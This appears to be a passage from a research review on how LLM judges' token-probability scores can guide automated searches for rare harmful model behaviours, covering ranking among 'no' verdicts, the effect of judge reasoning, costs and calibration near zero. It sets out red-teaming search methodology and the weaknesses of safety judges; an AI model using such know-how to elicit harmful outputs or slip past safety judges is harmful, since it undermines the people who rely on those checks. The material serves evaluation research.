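*VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how well a score ranks candidates that all received the same verdict. It tested how well a judge's confidence in its verdict separates its correct judgments from its mistakes. In one task, the judge sorted a company's records into "Critical" and "Non-Critical". Before any training for the task, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave nearly all the records the same verdict and was right about 30% of the time. Separating its correct judgments from its mistakes was therefore almost the same as separating the two kinds of record. The token probabilities did this with an AUROC of about 0.63, which is better than chance but much weaker than most of the soft scores in the table above.

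A score from the same judge's activations reached 0.83. For each verdict, Xu and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the wrong judgments from that of the correct ones, then measured how closely each new activation pointed in the resulting direction. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, using a separate direction for each verdict reached 0.81 on the company's task. A single direction calculated from all verdicts together reached only 0.67, because differences between the verdicts obscured the differences between right and wrong judgments.

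This evidence suggests that candidates with the same verdict can still be ranked to some extent, and that the verdict token captures only part of that ranking. But both kinds of record were common in Xu and colleagues' task. The result doesn't show what happens when 1 candidate in 10,000 is positive, or whether the judge ranks the true negatives by how close they are to the behaviour.

Liu and Zhao's experiments show that scores can also move for reasons unrelated to the question, such as the number of details the judge has to check. They asked the judge to check four additional true details alongside memory notes that earlier conversations supported, leaving the notes and their support unchanged. On the Qwen3 model, the median log-odds fell by 7.7, which divides the odds by about 2,200, while the share of notes that the judge accepted fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Removing all the support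 for a claim had a much larger effect, typically lowering the log-odds by 28 to 37 in a separate test on the same model. Removing redundant evidence lowered them by at most 1.4.

### Testing the order among failures

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, state that a search needs a score that takes informative values on finished attempts in which the event did not occur. They explain that such a score is hard to learn from examples because ordinary attempts so rarely include the event. A judge model avoids this shortage because its developers trained it on other data, but that training does not ensure that it gives higher scores to failed attempts that came closer to success.

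To test whether the soft score still ranks responses that all received "no", researchers could group them by score, with perhaps one group for each factor of ten. People would then carefully read the same number of responses from each group without seeing the scores. If the ranking is meaningful, the higher groups will contain more real instances that the judge missed. The samples have to be large. If 1 in 100 responses in the top group and 1 in 10,000 in the bottom group are real instances, reading 1,000 from each would turn up about 10 in the top group and probably none in the bottom. Comparing responses of similar length to the same request would help rule out that the score only tracks topic or length.

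If the judge never overlooks a real instance, even careful reviewers will find none among the "no" candidates, whatever their scores. The higher-scored candidates may still be better starting points for further search, and testing that requires continuing the search from both high-scored and low-scored ones. Researchers would pair two "no" candidates from the same round and target behaviour, one scored high and one scored low, then run several searches from each with equal budgets and count how often each led to a success. People, or a judge that played no part in the search, should confirm the successes.

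Statisticians use a method that relies on the same kind of progress. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapt it to estimate how often a small language model's most likely next token is a particular rare one. The method, adaptive multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones:

P(s ≥ τ) = Π P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1})

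Here s is a score, τ is the threshold that defines the event, and the levels L_k rise towards τ. At each level, the method discards the samples that score below L_k, copies the rest and varies the copies. If one sample in ten passes each level, six levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In Parulekar and Liu's problem, a sample that reaches the final threshold is an instance of the event by definition. A judge's score doesn't guarantee this, because a search that raises the score from 0.0001 to 0.5 finds a response to which the judge answers "yes", but the response may still not show the behaviour.

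Logs of past searches can't replace the paired experiment, because a search normally drops its low-scored candidates, so the logs don't show where those candidates would have led. A new search can collect this evidence by using a small part of its budget, perhaps a tenth, on randomly chosen "no" candidates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends keeping every prompt and response in order, along with the scores and the decisions based on them, which would make the comparison possible afterwards. It also warns that a judge's validation may not carry over once its scores are used to select the best of several responses. The test should therefore include the candidates that the search picked, because their scores are the most likely to be too high by chance.

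## What happens when the judge reasons before answering?

The soft scores described so far come mostly from judges that answer immediately. Many judges write out their reasoning first, either because the prompt asks for it (chain-of-thought prompting) or because their developers trained them to reason by default. Reasoning often makes the verdict more accurate, but it also pushes the probability at the verdict token to nearly 0 or 1, which removes the graded signal that a search needs.

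### The verdict token repeats the conclusion

A judge predicts its verdict token from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the response gives no usable instructions", the next answer is almost certain to be "no", however close the decision was when the judge began. A different opening sentence might have led to the opposite conclusion. If r is a reasoning text, the judge's overall probability of "yes" for input x and response y is

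P(yes | x, y) = Σ P(yes | x, y, r) · P(r | x, y)

with the sum running over every reasoning the judge could write. Reading the verdict token after one reasoning gives P(yes | x, y, r) for that reasoning alone. Suppose 3% of the possible reasonings conclude "yes". The token's probability of "yes" might be 0.9999 after one of those and 0.0001 after any other, but it would never be 0.03. The remaining uncertainty lies in which reasoning the judge happens to write.

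In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They checked how well the probability of an answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. They also tested a second measure, the share of ten sampled answers to each question that agreed with the most common one. The table gives their results on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems.

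| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement among 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Version trained to reason by default | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The model that reasons by default gave the most correct answers, but its token probabilities no longer helped to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Agreement among samples became more informative on MathVista but less informative on a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

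To find the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 cases from another benchmark in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked each mention and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Most of the drop in the score therefore occurred because the model had already written its answer. Masking would be harder to apply to a judge, because its reasoning can express "no" in many ways without using the word.

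### Two failed attempts to read the alternatives

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) met the same obstacle with judges that check claims against evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. They often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting", and Xu wanted to know whether "conflicting" had been a close second.

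The first attempt required the judge to answer with a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text. The letters for the other three verdicts had log-probabilities between −24 and −30 (probabilities of about 4 × 10^−11 to 10^−13). The letter was also not always the first token.

For the second attempt, Xu went back to the original prompt, which asked the judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for a structured reply with a reasoning field before the verdict field. Across 279 readable replies, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 of these replies, the judge answered "supports" or "refutes" for a claim labelled "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concluded that the verdict token only records a decision already made in the reasoning.

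The verdicts were unstable despite these near-certain probabilities. When the same model ran on a different hosting service, with the same prompt and greedy decoding, it gave the same verdict in only 217 of the 279 cases. Rounding noise like that described earlier may have changed an early word of the reasoning.

A judge may still recognise a missing alternative. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked other judges whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had originally taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. For gpt-oss-120b, this follow-up question failed Xu's validity checks, so it is unclear whether that model had noticed the conflicts.

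A program that needs both a graded score and an explanation can ask the judge for the verdict first. The verdict token's probabilities may still be nearly binary, as they were for some judges in the previous section, but not because of reasoning the judge has already written. The drawback is that the explanation comes too late to improve the verdict and may simply justify it.

### What one short reasoning costs

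*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of direct and reasoned scores. Its judges mostly gave grades from 1 to 9. The mode of a judge's grade distribution is the most likely grade, which greedy decoding outputs, and the mean is the probability-weighted average, which *G-Eval* used. For a yes-or-no verdict, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the mode is the output verdict and the mean is the soft score.

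Wang and colleagues tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of response pairs for which the better response is known. In the pointwise setting, the judge graded each response separately. In the pairwise settings it saw both responses and either graded them or chose between them. The mean picked the better response more often than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. These are the pointwise accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

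| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, direct | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points on average, but the accuracy of the mode by only 1.4. Reasoning had narrowed the distribution of grades, so the mean provided little information beyond the mode. On grades rescaled to 0–1, GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without it. Across both grading settings, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

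Much of the mean's advantage came from ties. When GPT-4o graded directly, its most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean chose the better response in 72% of those. For Llama, the figures were 35% and 69%. The same kind of tie occurs in a search when every verdict is "no", although the tied responses in RewardBench were not necessarily at the bottom of the scale.

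Reasoning did help the smaller judges when they had to choose between two responses instead of grading them. Without reasoning, the mean's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama on RewardBench and from 75.4% to 33.4% for Prometheus on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is hard enough for a small model that the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost detail.

The listwise experiments, in which the judge orders several responses at once, used only GPT-4o. On a set of prompts with seven responses each, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate (86.4% and 86.1%), but the mean had a much lower squared error (0.087 against 0.138). Asking the judge to compare every pair before writing its list lowered the accuracy of both by about four points.

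All these judges wrote a brief explanation with greedy decoding, and Wang and colleagues read the probabilities after that one explanation instead of averaging over several. Their result shows how much a single short explanation worsens the ranking of responses, but not whether a judge whose probabilities are averaged over many explanations would also rank them worse than a judge that answers directly.

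### Averaging over many reasonings

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used a score that recovers the lost gradation. The judge writes K independent reasonings, r_1 to r_K, and the program averages the probability of "yes" after each one:

s_K = (1/K) Σ P(yes | x, y, r_i)

This is an estimate of the overall probability given at the start of this section. Zhang and colleagues trained models to check solutions to maths problems this way, usually with K = 32. A trained 9-billion-parameter judge raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions.

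Two of their examples show how the 32 verdicts produce the score. One faulty solution received 0.438, which is what 14 confident "yes" verdicts out of 32 would give. Another received 0.0015. A single confident "yes" would have raised that average to at least 0.03, so all 32 reasonings must have ended in "no", and the 0.0015 came from the small probability of "yes" that remained at the verdict tokens.

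Averaging works well when a fair share of the reasonings disagree, but in a search for rare behaviour nearly all of them may end in "no". If 1 reasoning in 1,000 ends in "yes", 100 samples will usually contain none, as with the repeated votes described earlier. In a round of 100 candidates with this same probability, about ten would get one "yes" by luck and score roughly 0.01. The others would score almost 0, so a search that kept the ten highest-scoring candidates would be choosing at random.

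If about 1 in 1,000 of the judge's reasonings ends in "yes", the search must sample about 3,000 per candidate to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". Estimating the share of "yes" answers to within about a third of its value takes around 10,000. The signal is therefore sparse again, which is the problem the soft score was meant to fix, because so few of the judge's sampled reasonings end in "yes".

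The probabilities left on the other verdicts do not solve this. In each of Xu's replies, they added up to at most 0.00002. Differences that small may depend more on how firmly the judge's reasoning stated its conclusion than on how close the response came to the behaviour. Commercial interfaces that hide the log-probabilities of reasoning models don't return even these, so the program can only count verdicts.

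Shortening the judge's reasoning would reduce the compute needed, but not by nearly enough. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared the final answers of five reasoning models with trial answers taken at each step, and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had already reached its answer. Stopping at that point would roughly halve the compute, but the example above needs thousands of reasoning traces per candidate.

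### Does reasoning make a better judge?

Reasoning before answering can help a judge catch mistakes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model gained about 10 points on average and used less than twice the computation. Its accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons rose from 60% to 79%.

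The gain was smaller on safety questions, which are closer to the questions used in an adversarial search. Reasoning raised that model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, while a rubric without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. The rubric defined a correct refusal and listed subtle ways a response could fail. It also worked better than reasoning for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it made the smallest model worse.

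In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the subject. They gave small judges a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and allowed either 10 or 8,192 tokens to reach a verdict. Of the 13 judges that could answer with or without reasoning, 8 did better without it on maths, where they could often compare the final answers. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning, and Qwen3-4B rose from 71% to 95% on one test of resolving pronouns. Three other models always reason and used up all 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so a search can't get a direct score from such a model just by asking for a short answer.

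Reasoning helps a judge considerably when it has to work out whether an answer is correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared decision models of the kind described earlier with judges that reason. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs that differ in correctness, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, but a typical judgment took 117 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a decision model of the same size.

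### Guiding with one judge and confirming with another

To save money, a search can use a direct judge to rank all its candidates and a reasoning judge to check only the best few. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a cost of $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on safety, chat quality and checking answers against supplied evidence, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, maths, code and logic puzzles. A direct judge is therefore more likely to be reliable for detecting flattery or harmful advice, which a reader can see in the response, than for detecting a hidden flaw in a program.

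The table applies those prices to one round of 100 candidates and to the 300 rounds needed in the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour. Longer transcripts would raise all the costs.

| Arrangement | Cost per round | Cost of 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge on every candidate | $0.004 | $1.30 |
| Direct judge on every candidate, one reasoning on each of the top 5 | $0.065 | $20 |
| One reasoning on every candidate | $1.22 | $365 |
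| 100 reasonings on every candidate | $122 | $36,500 |

A search should pass its highest-scoring candidates to the reasoning judge, however low their scores are. It can also pass on a few random candidates to find out how often the direct judge gives a real success a low score. The usual rule for combining two judges would not suit this search, because it uses the second judge only when the first is not confident enough. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its most likely label had a high enough probability and otherwise used GPT-6. On 1,610 response pairs, this sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. But scores of 0.001 and 0.02 are both very confident "no" verdicts, so under this rule the reasoning judge would never evaluate either candidate.

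Sampling several reasonings per candidate also becomes practical at the confirmation stage. With 20 reasonings for each of the top five candidates, a round would take about as much compute as one reasoning on every candidate. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) pooled independent reviews of long reasoning texts and found that independent sampling provided most of the gain in accuracy, even when every reviewer was the same model.

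The reasoning judge adds little if it repeats the direct judge's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of decision models, cites a comparison on rubric questions in which 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's confident errors. The survey recommends measuring how far two judges' errors overlap before combining them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that combining judges could still save money, since on seven of its test sets a combination matched the best language-model judge at 6% to 47% of that judge's cost.

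Another option is to reason only once, before the search begins. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models reached 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. When 16 responses shared one reference, the cost per question was $0.0051 with Jev and $0.0827 with GPT-5.6 reasoning about the responses.

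This sharing is even more worthwhile in a search, because thousands of candidates can target the same behaviour. A jailbreak has no single correct response to use as a reference, but a reasoning model could write a detailed rubric for the behaviour, like the one that helped Jayarao and colleagues' judges on safety questions. The direct judge would then apply the rubric to every candidate and still return a soft score.

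## Are the judge's probabilities calibrated near zero?

The size of the soft scores matters as well as their order when a search averages them over several responses, compares them with a threshold or treats them as frequencies. For those uses, about 1 in 1,000 candidates with a soft score of 0.001 should actually show the behaviour. Researchers have found large calibration errors in judges' token probabilities, but the studies described below do not measure how often candidates scored under 1% actually show the behaviour.

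### A measure that misses hundredfold errors

A judge is calibrated, in the definition that Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) give in *TCE*, if for every score q it can produce,

P(behaviour present | soft score = q) = q

To test this, researchers sort labelled items into bins of similar score and compare each bin's average score with its share of positives. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

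ECE = Σ_b (N_b / N) · |ȳ_b − s̄_b|

Here N_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the total number of items, ȳ_b is the share of positives in the bin, and s̄_b is its average score. The bins are usually equal-width intervals between 0 and 1.

Suppose every item has a 0.00001 chance of being positive and the judge gives every item a score of 0.001. The scores are 100 times too high, yet the ECE is only 0.00099. Other common measures also barely change. Compared with perfect calibration, the Brier score (the average squared difference between score and outcome) rises by about 0.000001, and the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) rises by about 0.0009. Matsubara and colleagues make the same point. A score of 0.0001 for a true rate of 0.01 is 100 times too low, but its error of 0.0099 is slightly smaller than the error of 0.01 from a score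 of 0.49 for a true rate of 0.50.

Binning also hides errors near zero. With ten equal bins, all scores below 0.1 share one bin. Suppose half the items in it score 0.0001, half score 0.0199, and 1% of each half are positive. The average score then matches the positive rate, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though half the scores are too low by a factor of 100. Many studies also bin the judge's confidence in its verdict, which is the larger of s and 1 − s. A soft score of 0.001 then counts as a confidence of 0.999 and goes into the same bin as the most confident "yes" verdicts.

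Tail calibration avoids these problems by comparing small probabilities as ratios. One can give each factor of ten its own bin and report log10(s̄_b / ȳ_b), which is 0 for a calibrated bin and 2 in the first example. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that distinguishing 0.01 from 0.001 is extremely difficult but may matter much more for rare events than distinguishing 0.3 from 0.301. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) uses the term differently, for forecasts of how far an extreme outcome will exceed a high threshold.

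Matsubara and colleagues propose replacing the differences with a statistical test. Their measure is the percentage of scores that differ significantly from the labels in their bin. It can detect the error in the first example, but only with enough labels. A sample of 1,000 labelled items would almost certainly include no positives, but a true rate of 0.001 would also produce none 37% of the time, so the measure would be 0%. With 10,000 items, a true rate of 0.001 would produce ten positives on average, but the sample would include none or one, so the measure would be 100%.

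### What a direct check costs

If a group of n labelled items has a true positive rate of p, the relative standard error of the observed rate is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

Estimating a rate with a relative standard error of 50% requires about four expected positives. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means labelling 40,000 items, which would take one person about 17 working weeks at a minute per item. The estimate would still be rough, because four positives in 40,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.3 to 2.6 in 10,000.

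A sample with no positives gives only an upper limit on the true rate of positives. If the rate were 3/n, a sample of n items would contain no positives about 5% of the time, so 3,000 negatives in a row show only that the rate is probably below 0.001. They can't distinguish a rate of 0.0005 from one of 0.000001.

| True rate | Items for 50% relative standard error | Items for 20% relative standard error | Consecutive negatives needed to put the rate below this level |
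|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 2,500 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 2,500,000 | 300,000 |

These numbers apply to each range of scores separately, so checking three factors of ten takes three separate samples. Much larger samples are practical only when a program can recognise the event. Parulekar and Liu used 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to get their reference probabilities for rare next tokens. Even so, a token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times, so its estimated probability had a relative standard error of 48%.

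The reviewers' false positive rate also has to be lower than the rate they are measuring. Suppose 4 of 40,000 responses are real instances and reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless responses as positive. They would report about 40 false positives and the 4 real instances, making the rate look about 11 times as high as it is. A second reviewer could reread just the marked responses and remove most of the false positives, but would not find any real instances the first reviewers missed.

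Language models make far more labelling errors than this. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) compared four labelling models with a safety dataset's own annotations. The false-positive rate was 5.8% for the paper's own judge, which was trained for the task, and between 39% and 49% for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Even at 5.8%, the 40,000 responses would produce about 2,300 false positives. Some of the false positives in *ProbGuard* may be errors in the dataset's annotations. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had two language models relabel 150 items from public safety benchmarks, and each disagreed with the benchmark on roughly 6% of them.

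### An accurate judge whose "yes" is usually wrong

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 answers "yes" to 90% of real instances. If its false-positive rate is 0.01 and the prevalence of the behaviour is 0.0001, then in a million responses it answers "yes" to 90 of the 100 real instances and to 9,999 harmless responses, so only 0.9% of its "yes" verdicts are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, 98.9% of them would be correct.

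The chance that a response judged "no" is a real instance changes just as much. On the balanced test set, 9.2% of these responses are real instances, but in the search only about 1 in 100,000 are. With the same judge, a soft score of 0.092 for these responses would be perfectly calibrated on the test set and about 9,000 times too high in the search.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a response judged "yes" is real are the odds before judging, here about 1 to 10,000, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (0.9 / 0.01 = 90). *Agentic Security* points out that a second scorer multiplies the odds again. A "yes" from a second judge of the same quality raises the chance that the response is real from 0.9% to about 45%, and a third "yes" raises it to about 99%. This works only if the judges make independent mistakes. If the second judge is fooled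 by the same responses as the first, its "yes" adds no information.

### What distorts the smallest scores

Hu's study is the most direct evidence on how well soft scores are calibrated for harmful content. Hu gave six open-weight chat models about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked them to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass. Hu then normalised the probabilities of the two letters to get a soft score, with "A" in place of "yes". The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, and all six models were overconfident.

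The log losses give some information about the extreme scores. A judge that gave every item 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69. All six models did worse, with losses from 0.73 to 2.44, although the best of them answered 86% of the items correctly. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest loss despite an accuracy of about 80%. A correct answer has a loss of at most 0.69, so the model's wrong answers must have averaged at least 9.2. When it was wrong, it typically gave the right answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. Most of these errors were harmful items that it let pass. Wrong labels probably explain some of them, but harmful items with soft scores around 0.0001 must have been fairly common.

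Training does little to correct errors in such small probabilities. Language models learn to predict text by minimising log loss, and in the first example a hundredfold error added only 0.0009 to the loss. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can then change the probabilities a lot. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of Hu's harmless items and had an ECE of 0.37. A version further trained on reasoning flagged 17% and had an ECE of 0.11. That version also reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the training and the reasoning.

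The judge prompt also matters. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks with a reworded instruction, and the model kept its tendency to flag too much or too little in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the letters for the two answers reversed that tendency in four combinations. If a preference for one letter adds 2 to the log-odds, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.88, but a score of 0.0001 rises more than sevenfold, to 0.00074. Averaging the log-odds over both letter assignments would cancel a constant preference, but not shifts caused by the content, such as the drop of 7.7 that Liu and Zhao produced by adding true details for the judge to check.

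A calibration set with many more positives than the search will produce can make a judge look better or worse than it is. Llama's ECE is 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Nearly all the responses in a search are harmless, so its ECE there would be closer to 0.73. OLMo 2 7B shows the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on harmless ones, so it would appear well calibrated in a search for rare behaviour even though it missed 54% of the harmful items.

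The search may also produce candidates unlike anything in the calibration set. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that one decision model had an ECE of 0.045 when sorting requests in Portuguese, but 0.312 on the subset about dates and times. A search tends to concentrate on one kind of text, so an average over many kinds is a poor estimate of the judge's calibration error on the search's candidates.

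### Does any study reach below 1%?

*ProbGuard*, from August 2026, uses the target model's next-token probabilities at the start of a response to predict the chance that the finished response will be unsafe. This is a different quantity from a soft score. To obtain training data, Huang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations of each partial response and calculated the share that their judge labelled unsafe.

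After ten tokens, the method trained on observed frequencies had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.007 and 0.099 across nine combinations of three target models and three sets of prompts. P(True), the early method of reading a model's probability of "True", had an ECE between 0.23 and 0.36 on the same combinations. Training on observed frequencies seems to improve calibration a great deal.

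*ProbGuard* labels each partial response with the share of its 16 continuations that a judge marks unsafe, so the smallest share above zero is 1/16, or 6.25%. If the true chance of an unsafe response is 0.001, a judge that made no errors would give about 98% of partial responses a share of exactly 0. Averaging over many similar partial responses could in principle recover the 0.001, but the judge wrongly marks 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe, and those errors would hide a rate that small. *ProbGuard* therefore doesn't test calibration below 1%.

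*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, May 2026) reports probabilities below 1%, but for a different task. The study combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 judges on which of two responses was better, and used half the labelled pairs to calibrate the result. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, the log loss was 0.006 with the whole panel and 0.013 with the five most accurate judges. A loss of 0.006 means the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 0.994, so the wrong answer usually got less than 1%.

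This is good evidence that small probabilities can be accurate when there are many judges and many labels. But the study limited all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 and did not report how often answers with a probability below 1% were right. It also used the judges' verdicts instead of their token probabilities, so it can't show whether a single judge's token probability is reliable.

In June 2026, Zhang, Shan and colleagues, in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, studied a different kind of calibration. They asked a base model, which has had no post-training, to predict the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Their calibration measure is

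(1 − average error / 9)²

Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.63 on one benchmark, an error of a little under two points. The model predicted middling scores better than very low or very high ones. After training on 160 examples chosen to include enough extreme scores, its accuracy no longer dropped at the ends of the scale. The study suggests that rare scores need extra weight in training, but it measures agreement between grades and contains no evidence about small probabilities.

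Token probabilities near zero can be far too low on ordinary quality judgments. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared judges' probabilities with the known winners of 490 pairs of responses. In pairs where the token probability that response A was better was below 0.2, that probability averaged 0.03, but A won 31% of the time. When the judge instead wrote down a probability, those below 0.2 averaged 0.17, and A won 12% of the time.

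Hu found that written confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models, but token probabilities were better at ranking the models' errors in every case. Hu's written scale also ran only from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to separate 0.001 from 0.0001. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that written confidence was generally overconfident on the JudgeBench response pairs.

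### Correcting the scores

Recalibration methods use labelled examples to convert a judge's scores into better probabilities. The simplest ones work on the log-odds, L. Temperature scaling divides them by a number T:

L′ = L / T

A value of T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Minimising the log loss on the labelled examples gives the value of T. For Hu's six models, the fitted values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

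Platt scaling, in the form that Li uses, fits a slope and an intercept:

L′ = aL + b

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. If the scores are already calibrated, the fit gives a slope of a = 1 and an intercept of b = 0. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) uses the slope to check whether the predictions are spread correctly and the intercept to check whether their average matches the overall rate.

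Some software applies Platt scaling to the score s itself instead of its log-odds, which removes nearly all the differences near zero. With L′ = 10s − 5, for example, scores of 0.001 and 0.000001 both become about 0.0067. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) proves that this version can't correct even a perfect model when the share of positives changes, and that using the log-odds solves the problem.

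The correction for a changed base rate adds a constant. If the share of positives is π in the calibration set and π′ in the search, then

L′ = L + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π))

Adjusting scores from a balanced set to a prevalence of 0.0001 subtracts about 9.2 from each score's log-odds. This adjustment assumes that the scores were calibrated on the balanced set and that positives and negatives each have the same distribution in both settings. Phelps and colleagues note that it doesn't account for errors in the original model.

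Those errors can be large. Suppose a response has a true chance of 0.1 on the balanced set, but an overconfident judge triples its log-odds and gives it 0.0014. The correction then produces 0.00000014, while the right probability for the search is 0.000011, about 80 times higher. The overconfidence has to be fixed before the correction is applied.

The same reasoning gives a way to check the tail with fewer labels. Researchers can collect known positives and count how many get low scores, instead of reading 40,000 low-scored responses. Suppose 5 of 500 real instances score below 0.001, and 95% of harmless responses do too. At a prevalence of 0.0001, about one in a million of the responses in that range is then real. Reading responses at random would take about four million labels to measure that rate with similar precision. However, researchers must already know the prevalence, and the positives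 they have collected are probably the easy ones to find. If the unknown ones are subtler, a larger share of them will have low scores.

### Why the corrections extrapolate

When no labelled positives have scores near zero, the labels can't show what the correction should be there. Temperature and Platt scaling fit a line to the labelled scores and extend it beyond them. A 10% error in the slope changes the odds by a factor of 1.25 at a score of 0.1, but by a factor of 4 at a score of 0.000001. The range of temperatures in Hu's study has an even larger effect, turning a score of 0.000001 into 0.006 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.18 at 9.0, so a temperature fitted on one judge may be badly wrong for another.

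Small samples can make even the ordinary range worse. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for Jev, the decision model described earlier, on a few dozen judgments per task and tested them on hundreds or thousands of others:

| Task | Judgments used for fitting | Temperature | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
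| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

The correction helped only on HaluEval, which tests whether answers contain invented facts. For comparison, Phelps and colleagues simulated calibration sets of 100,000 or a million items, which would contain about 220 or 2,200 positives at their lowest positive rate, 0.0022.

More flexible methods don't remove the need for labels in the tail. Beta calibration, Li's preferred method, can fit one slope near 0 and another near 1:

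s′ = σ(a · log s + b · log(1 − s) + c)

Here σ is again the sigmoid function. When s is near zero, log(1 − s) is also close to zero and a controls the result, so a is well determined only if some positives have low scores. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve. It assigns exactly 0 to every score below the lowest positive score, which brings back the ties that the soft score was meant to break.

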